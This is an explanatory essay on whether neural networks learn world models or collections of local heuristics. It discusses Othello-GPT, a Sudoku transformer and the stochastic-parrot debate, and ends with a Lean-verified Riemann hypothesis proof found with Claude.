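Many psychologists now expect that people use both mental models and heuristics, whether or not the two kinds of explanation are compatible in principle. Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models has an intuitive system that builds a single model and a slower system that can search for alternative models.

Research on language supports the same conclusion. According to the "good-enough" theory of comprehension, people often form only a rough interpretation of a sentence but can analyse it in detail when they need to, as in proofreading. In *What Makes Language Models Good-enough?*, Asami and Sugawara (2024) asked 304 English speakers questions about sentences such as "The ball kicked the boy". When the correct answer was no, accuracy was 87 per cent if people had to remember one sentence and 67 per cent if they had to remember three. Accuracy stayed above 94 per cent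 when the correct answer was yes, so people seem to have remembered the words but not always who did what to whom. Asami and Sugawara also tested the language model BERT, and versions with fewer layers showed much the same pattern as the full model.

Psychologists who study choice distinguish between model-free learning, which repeats whatever was rewarded, and model-based learning, which uses knowledge of how actions lead to outcomes. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed a 2011 experiment to tell the two apart. People chose between two options, each of which usually led to a different second stage but occasionally led to the other one. Suppose someone chooses the first option, reaches the stage that usually follows the second, and gets a reward. A model-free learner will choose the first option again, while a model-based learner will switch to the second because it leads to that stage more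 often. People's choices showed the influence of both kinds of learning.

Children switch between strategies when they do arithmetic. Robert Siegler found that the same child may recall the answer to one sum, count up from the larger number for the next, and start counting from one for another. New strategies gradually become more common, but old ones persist, a pattern Siegler calls overlapping waves. In a 1987 study, average solution times suggested that children always counted up from the larger number. When Siegler asked the children how they had solved each sum, they reported using that method only about a third of the time.

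## Is a world model just a well-organised collection of heuristics?

Many psychologists accept that people use both models and heuristics. A more radical suggestion about trained networks is that a world model is just a large set of local rules, described at a coarser level. Othello-GPT gives this some support, since it computes and uses its internal representation of the board mostly through local rules.

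The argument has three premises: a compact procedure looks like a mass of local checks once it runs in parallel, a transformer has too few layers to run a long procedure step by step, and a network contains only simple learned functions.

### A compact procedure made of local checks

Binary addition shows how a compact procedure can turn into a pile of rules. A column produces a carry if both its digits are 1, and passes on a carry from its right if at least one of them is 1. A person works from right to left, one column at a time. A circuit can instead find every carry at once by checking each way in which it could arise. With columns numbered from the right, column 4 receives a carry if any of these is true:

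- Column 3 has two 1s.
- Column 2 has two 1s, and column 3 has at least one.
- Column 1 has two 1s, and columns 2 and 3 each have at least one.

In 1011 + 0110 (11 + 6), the second check succeeds, so column 4 receives a carry and the answer is 10001, or 17. For numbers with 64 binary digits, the circuit runs 2,080 such checks but still needs only a few steps, because it runs them all at the same time.

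Someone inspecting this circuit one part at a time would find 2,080 narrow rules and no sign of the column method. In the online discussion of the 2024 Othello report, one reader used an adder of this kind to argue that researchers could mistake an algorithm for unrelated local computations. Even an ordinary program for finding legal moves runs as a long series of local checks. Without the source code, a researcher could recognise the algorithm only from the order of the checks, and a parallel version has no such order.

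The first premise is therefore right, and the presence of local rules is weak evidence against an algorithm. But although parallel computation explains why the rules are narrow, it doesn't explain why some are unreliable. The adder's checks never produce a wrong carry, whereas neuron 421 in Othello-GPT sometimes pushes the model's representation of a disc towards the wrong colour.

### How much can eight layers do?

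An ordinary Othello program updates the board after every move, so a full game takes up to 60 updates in sequence. Othello-GPT has eight layers. Suppose it finishes computing the board position for move 20 in layer 6. When it processes move 21, its early layers can't read that finished board, because attention in each layer reads only what earlier tokens held at the same depth. Only the layers after layer 6 can read it, which leaves few layers to use it.

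The network therefore has to work with partly finished information. One participant in the same discussion suggested that this information consists of guesses that are probably right, which would make heuristics the natural solution. But partly finished information can also be exact, as *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* proves for a large class of tasks. An automaton is a system with a finite number of states and a fixed update rule:

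qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here qₜ is the state after step t, σₜ is the latest input and δ is the rule. A "shortcut" in this paper gives exactly the right states with far fewer layers than there are steps.

The method is the same as in the associative algorithm for shuffled cups, which combines moves without needing the current state and can double the number combined at each layer. In a corridor with three positions and a wall at each end, a step right takes a walker from positions 1, 2 and 3 to 2, 3 and 3. A step left takes the walker to 1, 1 and 2. A step right followed by a step left therefore leads from 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 2 and 2, and this combined move can be worked out before the walker's position is known. Every automaton has a solution of this kind, and many have one with a fixed number of layers for sequences of any length.

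However, the network's width has to grow with the number of states. A corridor has three, but an Othello board has 64 squares with three possible contents each, which allows about 3 × 10³⁰ arrangements, even if legal play can't reach all of them. Six rounds of doubling would cover a 60-move game, so Othello-GPT has almost enough depth for this method but nowhere near enough width. It might use the rules of Othello to get exact answers with less width, but the theorem doesn't show how.

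The paper also reports experiments on transformers with 1 to 16 layers, trained on 19 automata using sequences of 100 inputs. The best networks were over 99 per cent accurate on every finite automaton, but they were less reliable outside their training range. To tell whether a sequence contained an even number of 1s, they apparently counted the 1s and then used a memorised table of even and odd counts. Half the training inputs were 1s, so most counts were near 50, and accuracy fell when the count was unusual. An LSTM, which updates its state at every step, stayed perfectly accurate, as did a transformer that learned to write down each state and attend mainly to recent tokens.

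These transformers computed a shared internal quantity, the count, by a sound method, but relied on memory to convert it into an answer. Limited depth prevents a network from running the obvious step-by-step program in a single pass, but doesn't force it to use unreliable rules.

### Are simple functions all there is?

The third premise, which Sodium calls the heuristics hypothesis, is that networks generalise by combining learned heuristics in ways that never occurred in training. On this view, networks can also plan or have a world model, but both the planning and the model consist of heuristics. Sodium guesses that one pass through a language model might break down into a thousand to a million heuristics. If the hypothesis is right, "world model" is a convenient summary of one group of heuristics, and it is good enough unless someone needs to know why the model fails in a particular case.

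It's plausible that a single layer can't compute anything very complicated. But Sodium points out that several parts of a network may jointly carry out a function that none performs alone, and that simple rules are easier to find than complex structures, so the evidence overrepresents simple rules. The biggest problem is that a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any computation, so some versions of the hypothesis, as Sodium admits, are compatible with every possible finding. The testable part is the claim that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics.

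Even if they can, the original question remains open. Sodium counts any true-or-false operation as a heuristic, so the adder's 2,080 checks qualify, as do the parts of a pocket calculator. People understand those parts, and a calculator still follows a general method. The hypothesis describes what parts a network contains, but the disagreement about world models is mostly about how those parts fit together.

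### Rules with a common source

Unlike the items in an arbitrary list, the adder's checks all follow from one rule: a carry reaches a column if some column to its right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one.

Computer scientists use this idea to separate algorithms from arbitrary circuits. A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so adding numbers of every length takes a family of circuits, one for each length. The circuits in a family need not resemble each other, and each could have the right answers built in. Such a family could handle problems that no program can solve, such as predicting whether any given program will eventually stop. A family is *uniform* if a single program can write out the circuit for any length. The family of adders is uniform, but a family with built-in answers to an unsolvable problem is not.

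A similar test applies to Othello-GPT. All 960 patterns that can make a move legal on the 60 playable squares follow from one rule about trapping discs in a line, so the neurons that detect these patterns may be applying that rule in parallel. The rules the network uses to work out the board state look less orderly. For example, neuron 421 responds the same way whatever the colours of the discs on B4 and C4, and nothing in the rules of Othello implies that it should.

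The board's symmetry allows a further test. Rotating the board by 180 degrees, or reflecting it in either long diagonal, leaves the opening position unchanged, so a random game is as likely as its rotated or reflected versions. The move A4 corresponds to H5, D1 and E8. If a short description underlies the network's rules, the network should have a version of neuron 421's rule for each of the four moves, with the same omission. But four matching rules wouldn't prove that the network has one mechanism, because it could have learned the same rule four times from equivalent training data.

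### One skull, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) argues that it matters whether a network stores a regularity once or several times, even if its answers are the same either way. The paper compares two networks that produce the same image of a skull. Each network takes the position of one pixel and gives its colour, so the image shows the network's answer to every input.

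The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing their favourites from 15 variants at a time. The researchers trained the second, which had the same architecture but random starting weights, to copy the first one's picture of a skull. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear in early layers, and later neurons build on them. The trained network's neurons form an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the skull match only in the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while the same kind of change in the trained network distorts the whole picture.

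Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's internals fractured, because separate parts do the same job, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones. They considered whether the internals might be orderly in different coordinates, as happened when Nguyen reordered the numbers for a network trained on multiplication. But the internals still looked disorderly after a standard change of coordinates, and random changes to the weights still distorted the picture the network produces.

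Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have the same problem, and cite neuron 421's rule as an example. Another example is that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 animals. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake, but its training might have either unified the two kinds of counting or just covered more cases. The skull is an extreme example, since a network that learns only one picture gains little from storing symmetry just once. They leave open whether training on many skulls would change that.

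Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether such differences affect later learning. Their simplest task was the absolute value of a number:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

They built one network by hand to compute this formula and trained others on examples. They then retrained every network on positive numbers only, moving the slope of the function from 1 to 0.25 and back, 20 times. The hand-built network still handled negative numbers well, while the trained ones got much worse at them. This result depended on changing the slope in small steps. When the new target was a sawtooth wave, the hand-built network lost its advantage.

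Picbreeder's networks also forgot less than trained ones when the researchers retrained them on part of a picture, for instance to open the skull's mouth. But all the networks forgot a lot when the new target was an X painted across one side of the skull. Adding spare neurons to Picbreeder's networks made them forget more, which supports the view that their well-organised internal structure had reduced forgetting.

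The experiments are better evidence against entanglement than against separate rules. The hand-built network itself contains two local rules, one for positive numbers and one for negative. What unifies them is that a later weight, k, can scale both:

k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x))

If each rule had its own weight instead, training on positive numbers would not change the negative rule, and the network would forget nothing. The two designs give different outputs only partway through a cycle. When the slope is 0.25, the network with a shared weight outputs 0.5 for −2, while the one with separate weights still outputs 2. Lehman and Stanley measured performance after each return to the original slope, when both designs would be correct. Testing whether training on positive numbers also changes the outputs for negative ones would distinguish the two designs.

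Some researchers hope to produce unified networks by changing the training method. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes an additional training objective that rewards regular patterns like those in Picbreeder's networks. Ordinary training may already lead networks to represent independent parts of a world separately, according to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026). A world with five independent parts, each with three possible states, has 243 joint states, but separate predictions about the parts fit into only ten dimensions.

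### Structure that the network exploits

A shared state can link hundreds of rules, compared with the two linked by a shared weight. Suppose a network recognises 100 patterns in its input and must answer 20 kinds of question. Connecting every pattern directly to every answer takes 2,000 links. If the patterns instead fill in a shared state and the answers depend on that state, 120 links are enough, and one correction to the state can fix all 20 answers.

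Philosophers have long debated when an internal state of this kind represents the world. Resemblance alone is not enough, because almost any complicated structure matches something under some interpretation. Nicholas Shea argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that the system must also use the match.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) illustrates this with place cells in rats' brains. Each cell is most active in one location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to excite each other, so the connections between cells mirror the layout of the surroundings. According to several models of route planning, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest route to a goal.

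Williams adds that the match between a network's activity and the world has to explain why the system succeeds. The two might match by coincidence, or because both resemble some third thing that the network uses instead. If success depends on the match, damaging a small part of an internal map should disrupt the routes that cross that part and leave the others intact.

Local rules can fill in and read a shared state, so requiring a world model to have one excludes only collections of heuristics that lack it.

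### A lookup table and a list of streets

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not count a complete table of tic-tac-toe sequences and answers as a model of the game. Such a table needs 549,946 entries, counting unfinished games and the empty board, although the game has only 5,478 positions. But a short program that encodes the rules could generate the whole table, so the table would pass a test that requires only a short description.

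The lookup table doesn't meet the requirement that a world model exploit structure. On average, about 100 sequences lead to each position, and the table has a separate entry for each sequence, so correcting one entry doesn't correct the other 99. A two-stage table, which first converts the sequence into a position and then looks up the answer for that position, would have a shared state, but it would still need a huge list to convert sequences into positions.

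A street map stored only as local links is the opposite case. A town with 100 corners and four exits from each has 400 links, such as "east from the church leads to the bank". These links cover every route, because the end of one is the start of the next. Storing the end point of every ten-move route separately would take more than 100 million entries.

If the town is irregular, no short description can generate its links, so the list fails the test that the tic-tac-toe table passed. But the links match the streets, and a program that follows them one after another uses that structure. The short program and the long list of links together form a world model. This model doesn't need a consistent overall layout. The people who learned the maze with wormholes seem to have remembered distances and angles that fit no flat map, and they still found short routes.

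A short description is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a world model, but it is still useful for telling whether a network's rules amount to a compact procedure.

### A transformer that solves Sudoku

In Sudoku, every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 2.7 million puzzles, each written as a list of given digits followed by a solver's steps. The model solved 97.5 per cent of 150,000 new puzzles.

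Othello-GPT stores the contents of each square, but linear probes of this network identified a cell's digit only about 80 per cent of the time. In the middle layers, probes identified perfectly whether a digit was present in a given row, column or box. There are 243 such facts, nine for each of 27 groups, and they determine which digits can go in each empty cell.

Suppose a Sudoku cell's row contains 1, 2, 3 and 4, its column contains 5 and 6, and its box contains 7 and 8, which leaves only 9. In the middle layers, attention heads focus on particular regions, such as one box or three neighbouring columns. They lower the logits of digits already present there and raise those of absent digits. In the last layer, a neuron fires when a particular cell has only one possible digit left. It raises the logits of all nine digits for that cell about equally, but the right digit already has the highest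 logit of the nine, so the network outputs it. The network has 91 of these neurons, with one or two for every cell.

Interventions support each part of this account. Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the network's activity so that a digit seemed already present in a cell's row, column and box, and the network's preferred move changed in 99 per cent of 300 cases. Removing a head's usual output raised the logits of illegal digits in that head's region by 0.94 to 1.69, depending on the head, and slightly lowered them in a comparison region. On boards where two cells each had one possible digit, switching off the neurons for one cell reduced the probability of its correct digit by 0.59 and slightly raised the logit for the other cell.

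In some ways this network is a bag of local rules. Each neuron serves one cell, most of the specialised heads serve one region each, and the answer depends on the sum of their effects. But the rules for eliminating digits are sound, since a digit already in the row can never go in the cell. They narrow the options without determining the answer, like the parity count that Li and colleagues found in networks that track shuffled objects. All of these rules also follow from a principle that can be stated in one sentence. The network appears to have learned a compact method as many local parts, and the adder has a similar internal structure.

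The status of the stored state is less clear. Before the solver makes any guesses, a plain sum over the given digits shows whether a row contains a 5, so the state isn't *learned* in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense. But the network has learned which facts are worth keeping, since it preserves the contents of each cell less well even though they are just as easy to get from the input.

Kniazev and Fijalkow traced only the easiest kind of move. They did not work out how the network handles positions where every empty cell has several possible digits and the solver may have to guess and backtrack. In the training examples, the solver fills in every cell that has only one possible digit before trying anything else, so the specialised neurons may reflect the solver's routine as well as the rules of Sudoku.

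### Degrees and separate capacities

Some philosophers doubt that there is a sharp line between detectors, which respond to one condition, and maps, whose parts are related in the same way as parts of the world. This contrast is similar to the one between heuristics and world models. Nirshberg and Shapiro (2020) argue in *Structural and indicator representations* that detectors and maps differ in degree and not in kind, and Morgan (2013) also challenges the distinction in *Representations gone mental*. In a thermometer, for example, each height of the mercury indicates one temperature, but the order of the heights also mirrors the order of the temperatures. Similarly, four neurons that each detect one column of a grid form a small map if each step east passes activity from one neuron to the next.

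Beckmann and colleagues would ask about separate capacities, such as the taxi network's street map, position tracking and compass, rather than whether a network has a world model. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow for "local" world models, which explain a network's behaviour only for some kinds of input. They speculate that researchers will find nothing more complete in general-purpose systems.

These proposals fit the evidence better than a yes or no. A world model can consist entirely of local rules, but most collections of local rules are not world models. The rules have to share a state that mirrors the task, and the network has to use it. Beyond that, networks can differ in how compact their rules are, how much they reuse the same parts, and how consistently they treat the same situation when it arises in different ways:

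| | Shared state | Compactness | Reuse | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe table | None | A short program could generate it, but it has 549,946 entries | None | Complete |
| List of street links | The current corner | A short procedure with a long list of facts | Every route uses the same links | Distances and angles may conflict |
| Sudoku transformer | Digits present in each row, column and box | Many parts that follow from one short description | Rules for different cells use the same facts | High, though 2.5 per cent of puzzles fail |
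| Othello-GPT | The board | Rules for reading the board follow from a short description; those for building it probably don't | Rules for different moves use the same squares | High, but lower after a missed turn |

The table's perfect consistency shows that good behaviour reveals little about the other three properties. Reuse is hard to judge from a single task, because a state that is useful for every Othello move might be useless for anything else. There is some evidence of reuse in Othello-GPT. After a little further training, it was much better than an untrained network at telling which colour had more discs, which it was not originally trained to do.

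## Do these findings show that language models are stochastic parrots?

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a paper on the risks of ever larger language models. Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, wrote mainly about energy use, poorly documented training data and the prejudices that models absorb from it. The parrot appears in one short passage, but people now use the phrase for several different claims. (One of the four authors is Margaret Mitchell, a different person from Melanie Mitchell, whose essays on world models belong to the same debate.)

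### What Bender and her co-authors claimed

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses "language model" to mean a system that learns by predicting pieces of text, such as GPT-3. It starts from the premise that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. It argues that a model has no access to the meanings because its training data contains only the forms. In this account, the model writes by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that it has observed, guided by how probable the combinations are.

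On this account, a model's text seems coherent because readers interpret it as they would another person's words. They work out what a speaker believes and wants to convey, although nobody is trying to tell them anything. Bender and colleagues write that such text is not grounded in an intention to communicate, "any model of the world", or a model of the reader's state of mind.

They also cite experiments in which models did worse on tests of understanding after researchers removed accidental clues. Melanie Mitchell gives an example in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. A 2019 model judged whether one sentence implies another using features such as how many words the two shared. "The dog chased the cat" shares every word with "The cat chased the dog", but neither implies the other. The model's accuracy dropped sharply on sentences where the clue didn't help.

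### Three theses

| Thesis | Basis in the 2021 paper | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Models recombine surface patterns. | The parrot passage describes them this way. | Experiments on the inside of networks |
| Models have no access to meaning. | Training data contains only form, and no one intends to communicate. | Mostly arguments about what meaning is |
| Models can't generalise beyond their data. | The nearest claim is that models succeed only at tasks open to "manipulating linguistic form". | Tests on new problems |

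The first thesis can be true where the third is false. Beckmann and Queloz describe a mechanism called an induction head, which completes repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions Michael Jordan and later contains "Michael" again. When the model first reads "Jordan", one attention head records at that position that the previous token was "Michael". At the second "Michael", another head attends to the position with that record and raises the logit for "Jordan". The mechanism manipulates form without using meaning, as a parrot would, but it still generalises, working equally well on random tokens that never occurred together in training.

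Whether the first thesis is true depends on how strictly it is read. On a strict reading, a model counts which words follow which short sequences, as older systems called n-gram models do. Othello-GPT does much better than a table of the last five moves in Othello, which could need about 655 million entries (60 × 59 × 58 × 57 × 56) and would still get many positions wrong because a disc's colour can depend on earlier moves. But this result refutes a cruder view than that of Bender and colleagues, who contrast transformers with n-gram models, which handle far less context.

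On a loose reading, "stochastic parrot" means a model that computes which tokens are likely to follow the ones it is given. In *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) likewise describes a language model as a model of a distribution. This description fits every language model, whatever happens inside it, so no experiment on mechanisms could count against it.

### Meaning, and what defenders say now

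Evidence about mechanisms bears on one part of the second thesis. Othello-GPT's training data was also pure form, lists of square names, yet the network developed an internal representation of the board, and editing that representation changed its moves. Training on form alone therefore doesn't prevent a network from having a world model in the sense of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg. But Othello is an easy case because the moves determine the whole board, while ordinary text leaves most of the world undescribed. The lists also don't connect the token C5 to a square on a physical board.

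In *🎯🦜*, a sympathetic line-by-line reading of the parrot passage, Salvaggio (2026) adds that the sentence about world models concerns what the text is grounded in, not what the system contains. A language model may contain a model of its own closed world of language, but that model reflects how people talk rather than how things are. Even a chatbot with live data on whether a train has left receives that information as more text. People often learn about trains from text too, but they have also seen trains.

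Salvaggio uses "stochastic parrot" to mean a system that produces fluent text without informed intention or accountability. Bender and colleagues similarly suggested in 2021 asking whether a system, or the organisation that deploys it, is accountable for the truth of what it produces, which experiments on neurons cannot determine.

Bender's more recent statements are largely about how people describe the technology. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies, and classifies language models as machines for generating synthetic media. She also calls it an "unfounded assumption" that learning and intelligence are computable. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing systems by the tasks people build and use them for, and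 avoiding cognitive metaphors. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, Bender presents the parrot as a vivid way to convey that these systems don't understand.

Researchers could accept the advice about words like "think" and "know" and keep their findings. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model without any word for thinking or knowing, so someone who objects to saying that a network understands can still ask whether it has a world model.

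### Surface statistics or a world model

The Gradient essay *Do Large Language Models learn world models or just surface statistics?*, by Kenneth Li, who led the first Othello study, includes a parable about a crow. Two friends play Othello by a window and call out their moves. A crow that can hear them but can't see the board begins to call out legal moves of its own. One of the friends finds seeds on the crow's perch, laid out like the current position. When the friend rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position.

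The parable gives good reason to think the crow has a board, but it doesn't explain how the crow decides where to put the seeds. The crow might apply the rules of Othello, or it might follow several hundred habits, each for one small part of the perch.

A bag of heuristics fits neither of the two options in Li's title. Its rules are more abstract than memorized sequences and cover unseen cases, but unlike the rules of a unified model, they don't have to share a state or follow from one principle.

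The public debate had focused on two extremes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, held that a network learns a compressed, usable model of the world by predicting text. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University attributed the models' success to approximate retrieval from memory. In a 2022 survey, language processing researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

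### Melanie Mitchell's sceptical argument

Melanie Mitchell treats large collections of brittle heuristics as a third possibility. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*, she says the success of linear probes on Othello-GPT changed her mind about the evidence. She and some collaborators tried to disprove the result and failed. She accepts that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves.

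Her doubts begin with the 2024 report on heuristics. She requires a world model to be causal, abstract and efficient to use, and hundreds of rules tied to particular squares seem neither abstract nor efficient. If the report is right, she writes, the network is less like a modern mechanical model of the solar system than like Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets' positions. Such a network could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board. She suggests that larger language models may fail on unfamiliar problems for a similar reason, and concludes that strong evidence for abstract world models in them is still lacking.

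The argument is sound as a warning against reading too much into a probe. A network that stores the board may still be unable to simulate a game, explain it or transfer what it has learned. But the ten-by-ten board is a poor test of abstraction because Othello-GPT has no tokens for the extra squares, so it couldn't receive moves there even if it had learned the rule in its most general form. Different flipping rules are a fairer test, and networks trained on two versions of Othello used largely the same board representation for both.

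It is also uncertain whether these findings extend from small networks to large ones. Brittleness can have causes other than heuristics. The taxi network, for example, made illegal turns because it tracked its position poorly, even though its internal map was good. Mitchell writes only that brittleness is "possibly" due to heuristics.

She also hypothesizes that people form abstract models because their limited memory, speed and energy prevent them from learning enormous numbers of specific rules, and she suggests that machines may need similar limits to think more abstractly. One of her readers replied with the analogy that birds use power far more efficiently than aeroplanes, but aeroplanes have so much of it that this doesn't matter. A 2025 article in Quanta Magazine compares researchers who look for a world model and find only heuristics to the blind men who each touch one part of an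 elephant, but adds that heuristics in such numbers are "hardly worthless".

Mitchell remains sceptical. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she discusses why AI doesn't think or reason as people do.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz reply to Mitchell directly. They start from a remark by the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein about the kind of understanding that consists in "seeing connections", and distinguish three tiers of it:

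| Tier | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of one thing | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Separate things, in facts that may change | Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Many facts, through one rule | Addition on a clock |

Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that is active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it. When researchers amplified the feature, the model brought up the bridge whatever the subject, even naming it when asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's. The feature therefore responds to more than a particular string of letters, and it affects the output.

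The second tier also includes fixed facts, such as the fact that Marie Curie was a physicist, which MLP layers can store as links between features. In the third tier, a compact method replaces many stored answers, as happened in the clock network.

Beckmann and Queloz don't expect a model to have a single mechanism for each task. Claude 3.5 completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" through at least two paths. Words such as "plays" and "sport" raise the scores of sports in general, including football, while the name raises the score of basketball and suppresses those of other sports. Such paths can also conflict. Researchers have found a circuit that follows the logical form of a syllogism, but other circuits that respond to its content can override it, so models are less likely to accept a valid argument if its content is absurd. People make a similar mistake when they accept a conclusion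 because it is believable.

They share Mitchell's view that human limits push people towards simple principles, but draw the opposite conclusion. A language model can hold a thousand rules at once, so perhaps only human understanding needs simplicity. They grant that the model's kind of understanding is strange and very unlike the human kind.

This three-tier account describes the evidence better than a plain yes or no, but support for the tiers is uneven. The main example of principled understanding is the clock network, which learned only one task. For ordinary addition in language models, Beckmann and Queloz describe a bag of heuristics. The account also does not address much of the parrot thesis, since a model could have all three tiers without intending to communicate anything.

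### Heuristics inside, general methods outside

A language model could have broad abilities even if every computation inside it were a local rule. Nearly all the studies of mechanisms examine a single pass through a network, which produces one token or one move. Current systems write out long chains of reasoning, with a new pass for every token, and use tools such as calculators and proof checkers. The networks in these studies are also modest in size, from 25 million parameters in Othello-GPT to 70 billion in the largest Llama model.

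A network that writes out its steps can use a small lookup table to carry out a general method. To add two digits and a possible carry, it needs only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 facts. To add 478 and 256, it looks up 8 + 6, writes 4 and carries 1. It then looks up 7 + 5 with the carry, writes 3 and carries 1. Finally, it looks up 4 + 2 with the carry and writes 7, which gives 734. The same 200 facts are enough for numbers of any length, provided the network keeps its place and makes no mistakes. Someone who examined one pass through the network would find a lookup table, even though the whole process is the column method.

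Slips do add up. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time, a chain of 100 steps is right throughout only about 37 per cent of the time. A checker changes this. If one attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and the checker rejects every failure, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.05 of success, the chance of at least one success is 64 per cent after 20 independent attempts and over 99 per cent after 100. An unreliable source of ideas can therefore produce reliable results when combined with a reliable checker.

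The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. More attempts don't help if a faulty rule produces the same mistake every time. Many questions also have no checker. KataGo searched millions of positions and still lost to ring attacks, because its search relied on a network that evaluated the rings incorrectly. Heuristics may therefore leave a very capable system with blind spots.

### A proof found with Claude

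The view that language models have a low ceiling on ability is no longer tenable. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. Its 17 million lines are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the proof establishes the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

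Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude could not have retrieved the proof from its training data. This refutes the strong form of the third thesis. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that Bender and colleagues made, because Lean checks a proof entirely by its form, and mathematics in Lean may be the purest example of a task that a system can approach by manipulating form. But that claim rules out much less than it once seemed to.

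The proof also doesn't strengthen or weaken the second thesis. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof should be intelligible and give people insight, which this one has not done. According to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), the proof still lacked a complete human explanation on 25 November. These objections concern what mathematicians gain from the proof and don't affect its correctness.

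The proof also doesn't reveal the mechanism that produced it. Lean checks the steps the same way whether they came from a compact internal model of number theory, from millions of local rules with many discarded attempts, or from a mixture of the two. A clear human exposition wouldn't reveal the mechanism either, because a finished proof doesn't record how anyone found it.
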